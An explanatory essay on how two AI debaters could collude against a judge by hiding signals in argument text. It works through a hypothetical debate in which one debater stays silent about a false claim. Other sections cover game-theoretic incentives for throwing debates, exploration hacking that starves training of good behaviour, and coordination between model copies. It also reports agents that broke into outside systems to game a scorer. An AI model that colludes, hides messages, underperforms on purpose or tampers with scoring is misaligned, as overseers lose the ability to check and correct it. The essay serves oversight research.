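# Steganographic signaling between AI debaters through argument text

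## AI debate and hidden messages between the debaters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their overseers to check directly. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which side won. Debate is meant to help a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a long argument alone but could recognize it once an opponent points it out. This works only if the opponent tries to expose flaws. If the debaters could send each other messages that the judge overlooks, one could ask the other not to point out a flaw, and the debate would still look ordinary to the judge.

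Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not notice the message. Debaters collude when they coordinate for an aim of their own and so defeat the purpose of the debate. How much steganography could help them collude depends a good deal on how debate works.

### The debate protocol

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the basic game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole transcript and picks as winner the debater who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so the reward can be written as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Irving and colleagues also consider a graded version, in which the judge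 gives one debater any score between −1 and 1 and the other gets the negative of that score.

The paper's running example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it is warmer. The first debater objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge sees only one line of argument from a very large tree of possible ones, not a full list of considerations for and against each place. If both debaters are strong and both are trying to win, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

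Irving and colleagues made the intuition precise for an idealized case. Their proof assumes that the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose running time stays manageable as problems grow) and that both debaters play perfectly. Under these assumptions, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge checks a single debater's answer instead, it can settle only problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller.

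They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing them, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This is decent evidence that an adversary helps a weak judge, but it has little bearing on collusion because the players were search procedures with fixed, opposite goals and were not trained, so they could not have learned to cooperate.

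For serious use, Irving and colleagues propose training by self-play, the method behind the Go program AlphaZero, in which a model plays against itself and learns from the wins and losses. Each debater's opponent then improves at the same pace, which keeps the two sides evenly matched. This matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. The drawback is that the debaters are two instances of one model, with the same weights and different sides to argue. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) likewise describes debate as a model learning to win against a copy of itself.

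### Rebuttal and cross-examination

Debaters have to read each other's text to debate, so blocking that text to stop them from signaling to each other would also end the debate. The passport objection makes sense only because the opponent has proposed Bali, and the reply about expedited service makes sense only as an answer to that objection. Irving and colleagues discuss a variant in which both debaters write at the same time, to remove any advantage from going first, but each still reads everything from the earlier rounds. In another variant, they give each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes, because lies would then be easier to discover. This would also open a channel between the debaters that a human judge could not read at all.

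A debater can also affect the verdict by leaving a claim unchallenged. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog to a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If one claims that a certain spot is green and the other doesn't reveal that spot, which would expose a lie, the judge can treat the claim as conceded.

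Later versions of debate add cross-examination. In Hubinger's account, each debater may question an earlier version of the other, and the judge sees the answers. The questions go to an earlier version because the current one could exploit vague terms. For example, a debater who has claimed that a drug is "safe" might mean safe for healthy adults when challenged on one point and safe for everyone when challenged on another. A copy from earlier in the debate has no information about which meaning will be convenient later, so its answer fixes the meaning. In the idealized setting, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and that computer scientists believe to be larger.

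Cross-examination works only if the opponent uses it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyze a formal protocol in which one debater reports a probability in each round and the other, the cross-examiner, either accepts the figure or halts the debate to dispute it. The verifier, acting as judge, tests a figure only if it is disputed. Their limits on how often a debater can win with distorted figures assume that the cross-examiner is honest. If the cross-examiner had agreed to let a distorted figure through, the verifier would not test it.

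### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the standard scenario for steganography in 1983 and published it the next year. As Anderson describes it in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, who will put them both in solitary confinement if he sees anything in cipher. Ordinary encryption doesn't help them, because it hides a message's content but not its existence. They have to hide their plans in letters that look innocent.

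Simmons was considering a practical case in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to consider what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* later summarized the problem Simmons had found. Each message has content that everyone can read, plus *r* extra bits of authentication that prove who sent it. The sender and receiver can use *l* of those bits for a private message, which leaves *r* − *l* bits for authentication (15 if they divert 5 out of 20). The readable content doesn't change, so a monitor who checks only that content won't notice the private message.

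In steganography, the cover text is the ordinary text that a sender would have written with nothing to hide. The hidden message, or payload, is the information concealed in it. The shared key is what the sender and receiver know but the observer, or warden, does not, and it lets the receiver decode the message. Anderson makes the usual cautious assumption that the warden knows the method, so secrecy depends on the key alone. He also showed that the two parties need not agree on a secret beforehand if the sender knows the receiver's public key, though the receiver still holds something that the warden lacks. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) apply these ideas to language models in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. In their account, the two models must agree on a set of possible messages and on how to encode and decode them, without an open discussion that would give them away.

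In a debate, the debater whose turn it is to write is the sender, the opponent is the receiver and the judge is the warden. Like the warden, the judge sees every message, and each message has to look like argument. But a warden could forbid letters, whereas a judge needs the debaters to answer each other. Anderson observes that the warden's success depends on his model of ordinary text, and that the prisoners are in danger if his model is better than theirs. Debate is meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters, so this danger to the senders is presumably smaller.

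The judge in the basic protocol is also what Anderson calls a passive warden, one who reads and reacts. An active warden alters the messages he handles, as American postal censors did in the Second World War. Anderson tells of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient wrote back to ask which it was.

The size of a hidden message can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Three bits single out one possibility among eight, and *n* bits single out one among 2ⁿ. A message can also carry a fraction of a bit. Holland and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a list for any one marked entry and always returns a correct one. In one situation, three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half of the list; in another, only one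 quarter are. An observer who sees which half the answer came from can guess the situation correctly three times in four. If the two situations were equally likely at the start, the observer's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.81, so the correct answer also reveals about 0.19 bits of unrequested information about the situation.

### A verdict that turns on one bit

In a hypothetical debate, the judge is a county official who knows little about agriculture and has to decide whether a farm trial shows that a new variety of wheat yields more grain. Both debaters have read the trial's records, which are thousands of pages long, but the official only has time to check a page or two that a debater points to. Debater A argues that the trial shows a higher yield, and debater B argues that it does not.

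Debater A opens with three claims: fields with the new seed produced 12% more grain, independent inspectors weighed the harvest, and the farms drew lots to decide which would plant the new seed. The third claim is false, because the farmers chose for themselves. Those with the best soil mostly chose the new seed, which could explain the whole difference in yield.

In an honest debate, B immediately challenges the third claim and cites the enrollment page. The official reads the page, sees that A has no good reply, and correctly rules for B without knowing anything about wheat.

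Now suppose that A and B share a key. A makes the same three claims in an opening that any competent debater might have written. One choice A made in writing it carries a single bit, which B decodes as "do not challenge my third claim." B's rebuttal is sensible and true. It disputes the second claim because one inspector used to work for the seed company. A answers with a page showing that a second inspector weighed the same harvest and got the same figure, and B accepts the correction. The official, who treats unchallenged claims as agreed, finds for A, and the county buys the seed.

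Every sentence in this transcript reads normally, B has told no lies, and the official followed the instructions. A's false claim is no more convincing than it was in the honest debate, but B no longer rebuts it. The official cannot easily tell whether B left out the rebuttal deliberately or by mistake, because honest debaters miss things too.

The message needs only one bit because B only has to know whether to debate as usual or leave the third claim unchallenged. The key supplies the rest of the meaning. If B left the third claim unchallenged in every debate, A would not need to send anything, but the judge might learn to expect B's silence. The bit is useful because it lets A choose the debates in which B does this. A would need three bits to name any one of eight claims, and how many bits a few paragraphs of argument can hold has to be measured. B also loses the debate by doing what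 A asks, so any account of this kind of collusion has to explain why B would go along.

### Neighboring problems

If A had openly asked B in writing to leave the third claim alone, the official would have read the request and could have ruled against A immediately. That would have been open collusion. Motwani and colleagues count any coordination that departs from the system designer's rules as collusion, and call it secret collusion when agents coordinate through channels that look innocuous. The difference matters greatly to a judge, who can enforce a rule against collusion only when they can see it happen.

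Persuasion aimed at the judge is a different problem from signaling between debaters, because the judge is the intended recipient. Irving and colleagues worry that a very capable debater might talk a human judge into something dangerous, and part of their answer is that the opponent can win by exposing the attempt. This safeguard is of little use when the message is meant for an opponent who has agreed to cooperate. Holland and colleagues study a subtler way of influencing the verifier. In their illustration, a debater shows that a bridge is unsafe, as the task requires, but picks evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance was the cause, which is outside the question. The debater does this by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A debater could presumably signal to its opponent in the same way, but Holland and colleagues measure only what reaches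 the verifier, so their results are not evidence that debaters can coordinate.

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers have also asked whether a model could hide some of those steps from human readers in harmless-looking text. The sender and receiver would then be the same model working on one task, so they would have no conflict of interest. But in a debate, the sender of a hidden message has to win over an opponent whose stated reward is for defeating it.

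## Why debaters might cooperate against the judge

In the wheat debate, B had a winning objection but did not raise it. A debater that cared only about winning would never do this, and the designers of debate rely on that. Their argument is valid, but it assumes that the reward describes everything the debaters want.

### The zero-sum argument

If the winning debater gets a reward of +1 and the loser gets −1, their rewards always add up to zero. Any agreement that raises one debater's reward lowers the other's by the same amount, so no agreement can leave both better off. Tossing a coin to decide who loses on purpose doesn't help, because their average rewards also add up to zero.

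Debaters with exactly opposed interests can't both gain from an agreement, so even a perfect private channel would be useless to them. Firms that fix prices, by contrast, all profit while their agreement holds. Each could earn more by secretly undercutting the others, but their shared profit gives them a reason to enforce the agreement, and a regulator has to worry that they will find a way.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a mathematical model of debate in which both debaters know the true state of the world and one's payoff is always the negative of the other's. Every game of this kind has a value, which is an average payoff. The first player can guarantee itself this much whatever the second does, and the second can prevent it from getting more. Each debater can therefore guarantee itself a certain average payoff and has no reason to accept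 a deal that gives it less.

Newer protocols keep this condition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate as a two-player zero-sum game and counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, leads to correct answers on almost all questions. The essay *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* calls the zero-sum assumption critical and warns that seemingly helpful changes to debate might break it.

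### Debaters that care about the verdict

Suppose each debater values a wrong verdict at *b*, on the same scale as winning and losing, perhaps because both would like the county to buy the seed. Holland and colleagues describe a debater's aims similarly, as the task reward plus a weighted latent objective. B can win by exposing A's false claim, or deliberately lose by staying silent.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
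|---|---|---|---|
| B exposes the false claim | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B throws the debate | 1 + *b* | −1 + *b* | 2*b* |

The payoffs no longer sum to zero in every case, and the pair gains from a thrown debate whenever *b* is above zero. But only B gives up a win, so B prefers to throw the debate only if −1 + *b* is greater than 1. That means *b*, the value B places on the wrong verdict, must exceed 2, the difference between winning and losing.

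Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, finds something similar for two debaters under different payoffs. In his model, the debaters know the right answer and state their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. The judge picks an answer and credits a random debater who gave it. Every debater mainly wants the credit and slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. With two debaters, both answer correctly, because if one answered wrongly, the other would contradict it and win. With three, all answer wrongly, because each has the same one-in-three chance of credit as if all three were right, and each slightly prefers a wrong verdict.

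The debaters answer correctly when their number is even and wrongly when it is odd. This result assumes perfect foresight and only two possible answers, so it is a poor guide to how real models would behave. But it suggests that adding a third debater to make collusion harder could make it easier instead.

A copy might also count its opponent's payoff as its own. The opponent's win would then cancel its own loss, so any *b* above zero would be enough reason to lose on purpose.

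### Repeated debates

Now let the same two debaters meet again and again. Before each debate, a fair coin decides which of them has to defend the false answer. They have an arrangement under which the debater with the true answer throws the debate. If either one breaks it, both debate honestly from then on. Each debater gives the next debate *d* times the weight of the current one, where *d* is between 0 and 1. (The discount factor *d* can also stand for the chance that another debate takes place.)

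While the arrangement lasts, each debater wins half the time, so wins and losses cancel on average and each expects *b* per debate. After it ends, wins and losses still cancel, but the verdicts are right, so each expects 0.

The arrangement is under most strain when B has the true answer and could win. If B throws the debate, it gets −1 + *b* now and expects *db* + *d*²*b* + ... later, which adds up to *db*/(1 − *d*). If B betrays A, it gets 1 now and expects nothing later. Throwing is at least as good when

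−1 + *b* + *db*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1.

The terms in *b* add up to *b*/(1 − *d*), so the condition becomes

*b* ≥ 2(1 − *d*).

For *d* = 0.9, *b* must be at least 0.2, a tenth of what a single debate requires. At this discount factor, the whole series is worth ten debates, so a *b* of 0.2 adds up to the 2 points that B gives up by losing instead of winning. For *d* = 0.99, a *b* of 0.02 is enough. The threat to stop cooperating is also credible, because when *b* is below 2, each debater does best by debating honestly if it expects the other to do so.

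This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Both debaters value a wrong verdict equally.
- A thrown debate always produces a wrong verdict, and an honest one always produces a right verdict.
- Each debater notices a betrayal and remembers it.
- Nobody catches or punishes them.

The random assignment of roles matters most. If B always had the true answer, it would lose every debate under the arrangement, and the threshold would return to 2 no matter how long the series lasted.

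Irving and colleagues considered debaters that use information from past debates and concluded that this does not change optimal play because the games are zero-sum. The formula gives the same result when *b* is exactly zero, but when *b* is above zero, repetition makes a small shared preference much more dangerous.

Copies of the same model might cooperate against the judge even without memory of earlier debates, which debaters in training may lack. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility for separate runs of a research agent, which might coordinate without any contact because they share the same system. In a debate, each copy might likewise expect the other to choose exactly as it does. Before the coin toss, throwing debates is worth *b* on average and debating honestly is worth 0, so any *b* above zero would favor throwing,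 even in a single debate. This is speculative, since it requires the model to treat its own choice as determining the other copy's.

### Rewards that let both debaters gain

Designers can also create a motive to cooperate by choosing rewards that do not sum to zero. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters then have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy, on the principle of "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me." Their two examples are rewarding both debaters if both answers seem good and penalizing both if the debate is inconclusive.

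Suppose the judge gives both debaters +1 when both answers look sound, and otherwise gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. A debater that knows its own answer is weak gets +1 for certain by not attacking its opponent. Attacking can't get it more than +1, and if the opponent attacks back and wins, it gets −1 instead.

A penalty for inconclusive debates can also discourage objections. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and an inconclusive debate scores −2 for each side. B is losing but has an objection that would either convince the judge, with probability *p*, or leave the judge confused. Raising it scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than staying silent and losing only when *p* is greater than one third. B would therefore hold back many true but difficult objections, even if the debaters had made no agreement and exchanged no messages.

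Researchers have reasons to want debaters to cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that dishonest debaters in competitive protocols offered fake evidence and misled the judge with overconfident claims. It proposes rewarding both debaters for reducing uncertainty about the true answer. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains a conversation model and a feedback model toward the shared goal of producing safe responses without refusing too much. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues from a formal model that competition between debaters can be worse for learning than cooperation, though it also finds that small errors in the verifier's feedback can do disproportionate damage.

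Shared-reward designs make sense when the reward measures truth, but in debate the reward comes from a judge who cannot check the truth directly. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and decided against it for this reason. If honesty isn't defined in advance, the debaters could make false statements that are consistent with each other.

The best experimental evidence on shared rewards comes from mutual checking, a task related to debate. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, paired two agents for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solved a task, exchanged messages and then accepted or rejected the other's work. An agent was allowed to accept only if it had received the other's complete work log. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but the messages could carry only about a thousand, so the agents should always have rejected. However, the pair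 earned points whenever a verdict correctly judged the work, and the work was correct about 87% of the time. An agent that followed the rule therefore usually learned afterwards that its verdict had been wrong.

The agents never colluded in the first episode, but over the full ten episodes, both accepted without the evidence 65.0% of the time. This happened because they gradually relaxed the rule in notes they wrote to themselves after each episode. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although the agents sent no hidden messages and may not have intended to deceive anyone. The result shows that a shared reward and a memory can be enough to make agents stop checking. Because the two agents had no opposed rewards, it is weak evidence about whether debaters rewarded for defeating each other would do the same.

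Debaters might also change the reward themselves. Irving and colleagues mention that a very capable debater could hack the debate environment so that both debaters win forever. They reply that the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. But suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the opponent lets the attack succeed, it wins this debate and every later one, which is worth 10 points. If it reports the attack, it wins this debate and then expects to win and lose equally often, which is worth 1 point. Even an opponent that considers only the current debate gains nothing by reporting, since it wins either way. Irving and colleagues also worry that if debate is safe only because debaters never attempt such attacks, it may not be able to correct a debater that suddenly does.

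AI agents have already attacked a scoring system together. Luo and colleagues describe how agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 used a package repository as a message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Independent investigators concluded that the agents wanted the scorer to give passing marks on tasks that had no solution. The agents were not opponents in a debate, but the incident makes it harder to assume that debaters would not tamper with the scoring.

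### Why a penalty favors secrecy

A penalty for collusion can make secret collusion more attractive than open collusion. Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's objective into a main goal, such as increasing the value of an investment portfolio, and additional conditions, such as not committing fraud. They then state two conditions under which the agents have an incentive to collude in secret:

- Collusion, whether open or secret, serves each agent's main goal better than ordinary behavior does.
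- Agents caught colluding pay a penalty, and secret colluders avoid it.

Secret collusion then brings the gain without the penalty, so it beats both open collusion and ordinary behavior. Ordinary behavior beats open collusion only if the penalty is larger than the gain. Motwani and colleagues stress that collusion doesn't require an intention to deceive. Training toward a badly specified objective could produce it.

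Collusion cannot help both debaters if winning is their only goal, but it can if they both prefer wrong verdicts and take turns losing on purpose.

The second condition assumes that secret colluders never get caught. If a monitor sometimes catches them, collusion is worthwhile only while the gain is larger than the probability of being caught times the penalty, so raising the penalty helps only if the monitor catches some cases. With a gain of 0.5 per debate and a penalty of 10, a monitor that caught more than one case in twenty would remove the incentive.

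### Whether training would remove the motive

Supporters of debate can reasonably reply that the value *b* describes what a debater wants but is not part of the reward. B receives −1 when it deliberately loses a debate and +1 when it exposes A. Training strengthens whichever behavior earns more reward, regardless of what the model wanted. Because the copies share weights, anything one learns about exposing false claims is also learned by the other. A model that starts out colluding should therefore gradually learn to expose its opponent.

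Even rare exposures can have a large effect. Suppose B receives A's signal in 100 debates, deliberately loses 99 and exposes A in one. Its average reward is −0.98, so the exposure scores 1.98 above average, and a training method that compares each result with the average will strongly reinforce it. But if B exposes A only once in a million such debates, a training run with 10,000 of them has about a 99% chance of including no exposures. Every reward would then be −1, so training would have no higher-scoring behavior to reinforce.

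This gap is central to a safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They argue that debate training can limit how often the agent gives dishonest answers, as long as it does not deliberately underperform during training. They consider the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. One of their examples is a debater that withholds good counterarguments because it does not want humans to know about them. B's silence about the enrollment page would fit this description.

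Their safety case therefore needs evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, which they call an exploration guarantee. They do not yet know how to get a robust one, which they describe as a major gap. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training the other. If the researchers froze A in the wheat debate, trained B further, and saw A's reward fall sharply, B had probably been leaving good objections unused. The test works only if the extra training gets B to try objections it previously avoided. Another idea is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and use the best ones to estimate how much reward a debater should be able to find. If the trusted model found the enrollment page and B never did, that would be a warning sign.

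The reply also holds only if the judge rewards a debater for exposing the other. Buhl and colleagues expect a model to stand in for human judges in most debates, and they note that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained. If it did, B might lose the debate even after exposing A.

Training could also change B's behavior without changing its goals. B might learn to expose A during training, then go back to deliberately losing debates once it believed training had ended. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the training during deployment, with debates about the system's answers and actions and regular updates to the model. This would maintain the incentive to expose A, but the updates still cannot reinforce an objection that B never raises.

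Debaters could stop exposing lies even without a motive to collude. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to point out lies because there are none. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

Luo and colleagues show that, under the right conditions, training can teach agents to reject work that lacks evidence. During training, agents lost a point for accepting work without the log and nothing for rejecting it. On new sequences of tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. A trained agent also rejected such work when its untrained partner accepted it. But the untrained agents already rejected work in the early episodes, which gave training good behavior to reinforce. A simple text comparison could also establish whether the log had arrived. A debater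 that hides its best objections provides no examples of good behavior to reinforce, and a judge has no equally simple way to tell that an objection is missing.

### What a hidden message adds to a motive

A debater with a motive to cooperate still has to know whether its opponent will return the favor. Suppose that only a fraction *s* of B's possible opponents would do so. B faces the same opponent throughout the series, and finds out which kind it has after throwing the first debate. The future gain now arrives only with probability *s*, so throwing the first debate is worthwhile when

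*b* ≥ 2/(1 + *sd*/(1 − *d*)).

If *d* is 0.9 and one opponent in ten is willing to cooperate, *b* has to be at least 1.05. If B knows its opponent is willing, a *b* of 0.2 is enough. A message that only willing partners could send would therefore let debaters with much weaker preferences cooperate.

A can also use the message to tell B which claim not to attack. A knows which part of its case would fail under examination, but B might guess wrong and win by accident. B can then attack everything else as hard as an honest debater would, which makes the debate more convincing to the judge.

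B has reason to doubt such a message, though, because any debater benefits when its opponent holds back, including one that never intends to reciprocate. B can rely on the message only if the debaters that know the code are also the ones that would cooperate. Copies of one model nearly meet this condition, because the weights that would let them recognize a code also contain whatever preferences training has given them.

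## How two copies of a model could share a code

In the wheat debate, B read one choice in A's opening as an instruction to leave the third claim alone. B had to know which choice to look at and what each version meant. The debaters could not discuss this openly because the judge reads everything they write, so they would each have to arrive at the same code independently. Copies of one model seem well placed to do so because they have the same weights, but the same weights do not always produce the same choices.

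### Common knowledge

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, both know a code. A still has no reason to use it unless A expects B to look for it, and B has no reason to act on it unless B thinks A meant it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Motwani and colleagues explain that two agents can open a hidden channel immediately if their common knowledge singles out one code.

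Real agents can often manage with less than this. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A uses the code and is sending the signal now. If half of ordinary openings contain the signaling feature by accident, seeing it raises B's estimate to only about 18%. If one in a hundred does, the estimate rises to about 92%. A rare feature can therefore make up for a lot of doubt about the other debater, though the judge may also notice it more easily.

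Motwani and colleagues distinguish between what an agent knows from its weights and what it knows from its input, such as its instructions and the conversation so far. If two agents have identical weights and each one's input includes this fact, then everything in the weights counts as common knowledge between them. A debater that doesn't know its opponent is a copy might guess so, since debate training commonly uses self-play, but it can't rely on the opponent knowing the same things.

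Knowledge in the weights is also hard to retrieve. A model has no list of the facts it has learned, and it may give a wrong or garbled answer when asked about one. Two copies could therefore have the same code in their weights and still fail to communicate with it, because only one copy's instructions led it to recall the code.

### Schelling points

Two parties may also settle on the same code because it stands out to both of them. Such an option is called a Schelling point or focal point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Players who chose at random would win 1% of the time, but people do much better because many name 1, 50 or 100.

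A salience function formalizes this by scoring how much each option stands out to a player. A Schelling point is an option with the highest score. If both players have the same function and they break ties the same way, they will choose the same option. If their functions differ, there may be no option that scores highest for both. With two options, for example, the first might stand out more to one player and the second to the other.

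Two copies of a model should find nearly the same things salient when they read the same text. But debaters don't read quite the same text, because their instructions assign them different sides. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

### When copies need no message

Copies with the same information can sometimes coordinate without sending anything. In the wheat debate, both debaters have read the trial's records and can work out that A's third claim, about drawing lots, must survive. Suppose the model is disposed to deliberately lose any debate about farm purchases when it has the true answer. B then knows to leave that claim alone, and A can predict this because it is a copy of B. The rule depends only on the question and the records, which both debaters can see.

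This transcript contains no hidden message for a judge to find, and changing A's wording wouldn't help because B does not rely on it. Defenses against steganography therefore address only part of the problem of collusion between copies.

The debaters need a message when one has information that the other lacks. A debater can gain such information by reasoning privately before it writes, searching documents that its opponent has not seen, or making a random choice. For example, A might choose at random which debates it wants B to lose on purpose, so that the judge can't learn the pattern. B can't work out that choice from the question, so A has to send it.

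A message can also give identical copies different roles. Suppose two copies write at the same time under the same instructions, and exactly one must give way. If both follow the same fixed rule, either both give way or neither does. If each tosses a coin, exactly one gives way half the time. If they also exchange the results, the copy with heads can give way when the results differ, and both can toss again when they match. The chance that they are still tied after three exchanges is one in eight.

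An ordinary debate mostly avoids this problem because the debaters already defend different answers and take turns speaking. Two copies can follow the same rule, such as "the debater with the true answer gives way", and still take different roles. That rule works without a message only if both copies know which answer is true.

### The coordination index

Researchers can estimate how often two agents would choose the same option by asking many agents separately and comparing their answers. If *n* agents answer and *m* of them choose a particular option, the chance that a randomly chosen agent picked that option is *m*/*n*. The chance that a second agent, drawn from the rest, also picked it is (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1). Multiplying these and adding up over all the options gives the coordination index:

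CI = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 among three codes. The numerator is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 and the denominator is 10 × 9 = 90, so the index is 0.4. Two of these agents would choose the same code 40% of the time.

An index of 0.4 is impressive with 100 codes to choose from, but not with only two. Aharon and colleagues therefore also multiply the index by the number of options. Random choice then scores 1 on average, and with five options an index of 0.4 becomes 2, twice as good as chance.

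The index can be misleading for debaters because it compares agents in the same position, while a hidden message depends on how often senders match receivers. Suppose ten copies with A's instructions split 6, 3 and 1 among three codes, while ten copies with B's instructions split 1, 3 and 6 among the same codes. Each group has an index of 0.4, but the probability that a copy from the first group matches one from the second is only 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.21.

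### How often models have matched

Motwani and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In OpenAI's own version of the number game, two copies chose the same integer 49% of the time. Motwani and colleagues told one copy that it would encode a message and another that it would decode it, and asked both to settle on a scheme without communicating. The copies agreed 56% of the time when they only had to name a simple scheme, but 16% of the time when they had to specify a series of steps.

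The drop is unsurprising, because each extra step gives the two copies another chance to disagree. If three independent choices each match 55% of the time, all three will match only about 17% of the time.

The researchers also repeated the tests with no randomness in the model's word choice. Agreement on complex schemes rose slightly, to 20%, but agreement on simple ones fell to 40%. Without randomness, two copies given identical instructions should have produced almost identical answers, so the remaining disagreement presumably came from the difference between the sender's and the receiver's instructions. Debaters also have different instructions, so identical weights would not guarantee them a common code.

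These rates are too old to describe current models. Motwani and colleagues found that agreement rose with general ability across the models they tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so later models may well do better. But the copies only had to agree on a scheme, and their published examples were mostly ordinary ciphers, whose output a judge would not mistake for an argument. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents converge on broad families of schemes but seldom on every detail at the first attempt. Debaters that meet repeatedly might settle the remaining details by trial and error.

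Aharon and colleagues studied coordination more broadly, without asking for codes. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came with one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as a partner. The table gives average scores on the Amsterdam questions, where random choice would score 1. Each model row combines two or three large models from the same family.

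| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |

Under every instruction, the models matched each other more often than people did. But people improved by 0.73 when asked to coordinate instead of just pick, while the Llama models improved by 0.22 and the Qwen models by 0.15. Most of the models' agreement was therefore present even when they were asked only to pick. They matched mainly because they were alike, and only slightly because they were trying to coordinate. This is better evidence that copies could act alike without a message than that they could work out a code.

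Two OpenAI models with adjustable reasoning coordinated no better at higher reasoning settings and sometimes did worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option. Choosing the first option was a poor rule in the experiment because the order of the options varied between runs. It might work much better for two debaters, who read the same transcript in the same order.

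The models also differed from people in which options they found salient. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Most people guessing a partner's choice picked 2000, the only year in a new millennium, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. A human judge could therefore overlook a choice that stands out to both debaters.

In these questions, the players gained nothing by disagreeing. A second game was closer to debate because the players' interests partly conflicted. Two players divided a set of disks with different values, and each player assigned every disk to one of the two. If they assigned a disk to the same player, that player received its value. If they disagreed, both received a penalty. When a GPT-oss model played against recorded human choices, the two players together earned about 61 points on average, compared with 51 for two people.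 But disagreement hurts both players in this game, whereas a debater that exposes its opponent wins. The result therefore shows that a model can share out gains without communicating, but not that it would give up a win.

### Signals that pass through training

Other research suggests that a model's output can carry information that only closely related models pick up. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" on 10,000 of the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls.

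The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students that learned from the numbers of a teacher with no favorite animal showed no comparable change, so something specific to the owl-loving teacher's numbers caused the increase.

Worse traits can spread in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A student trained on this teacher's numbers gave such answers about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When the student trained instead on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct and harmless-looking ones, the figure was about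 8%. These solutions are closer to argument text than lists of numbers are.

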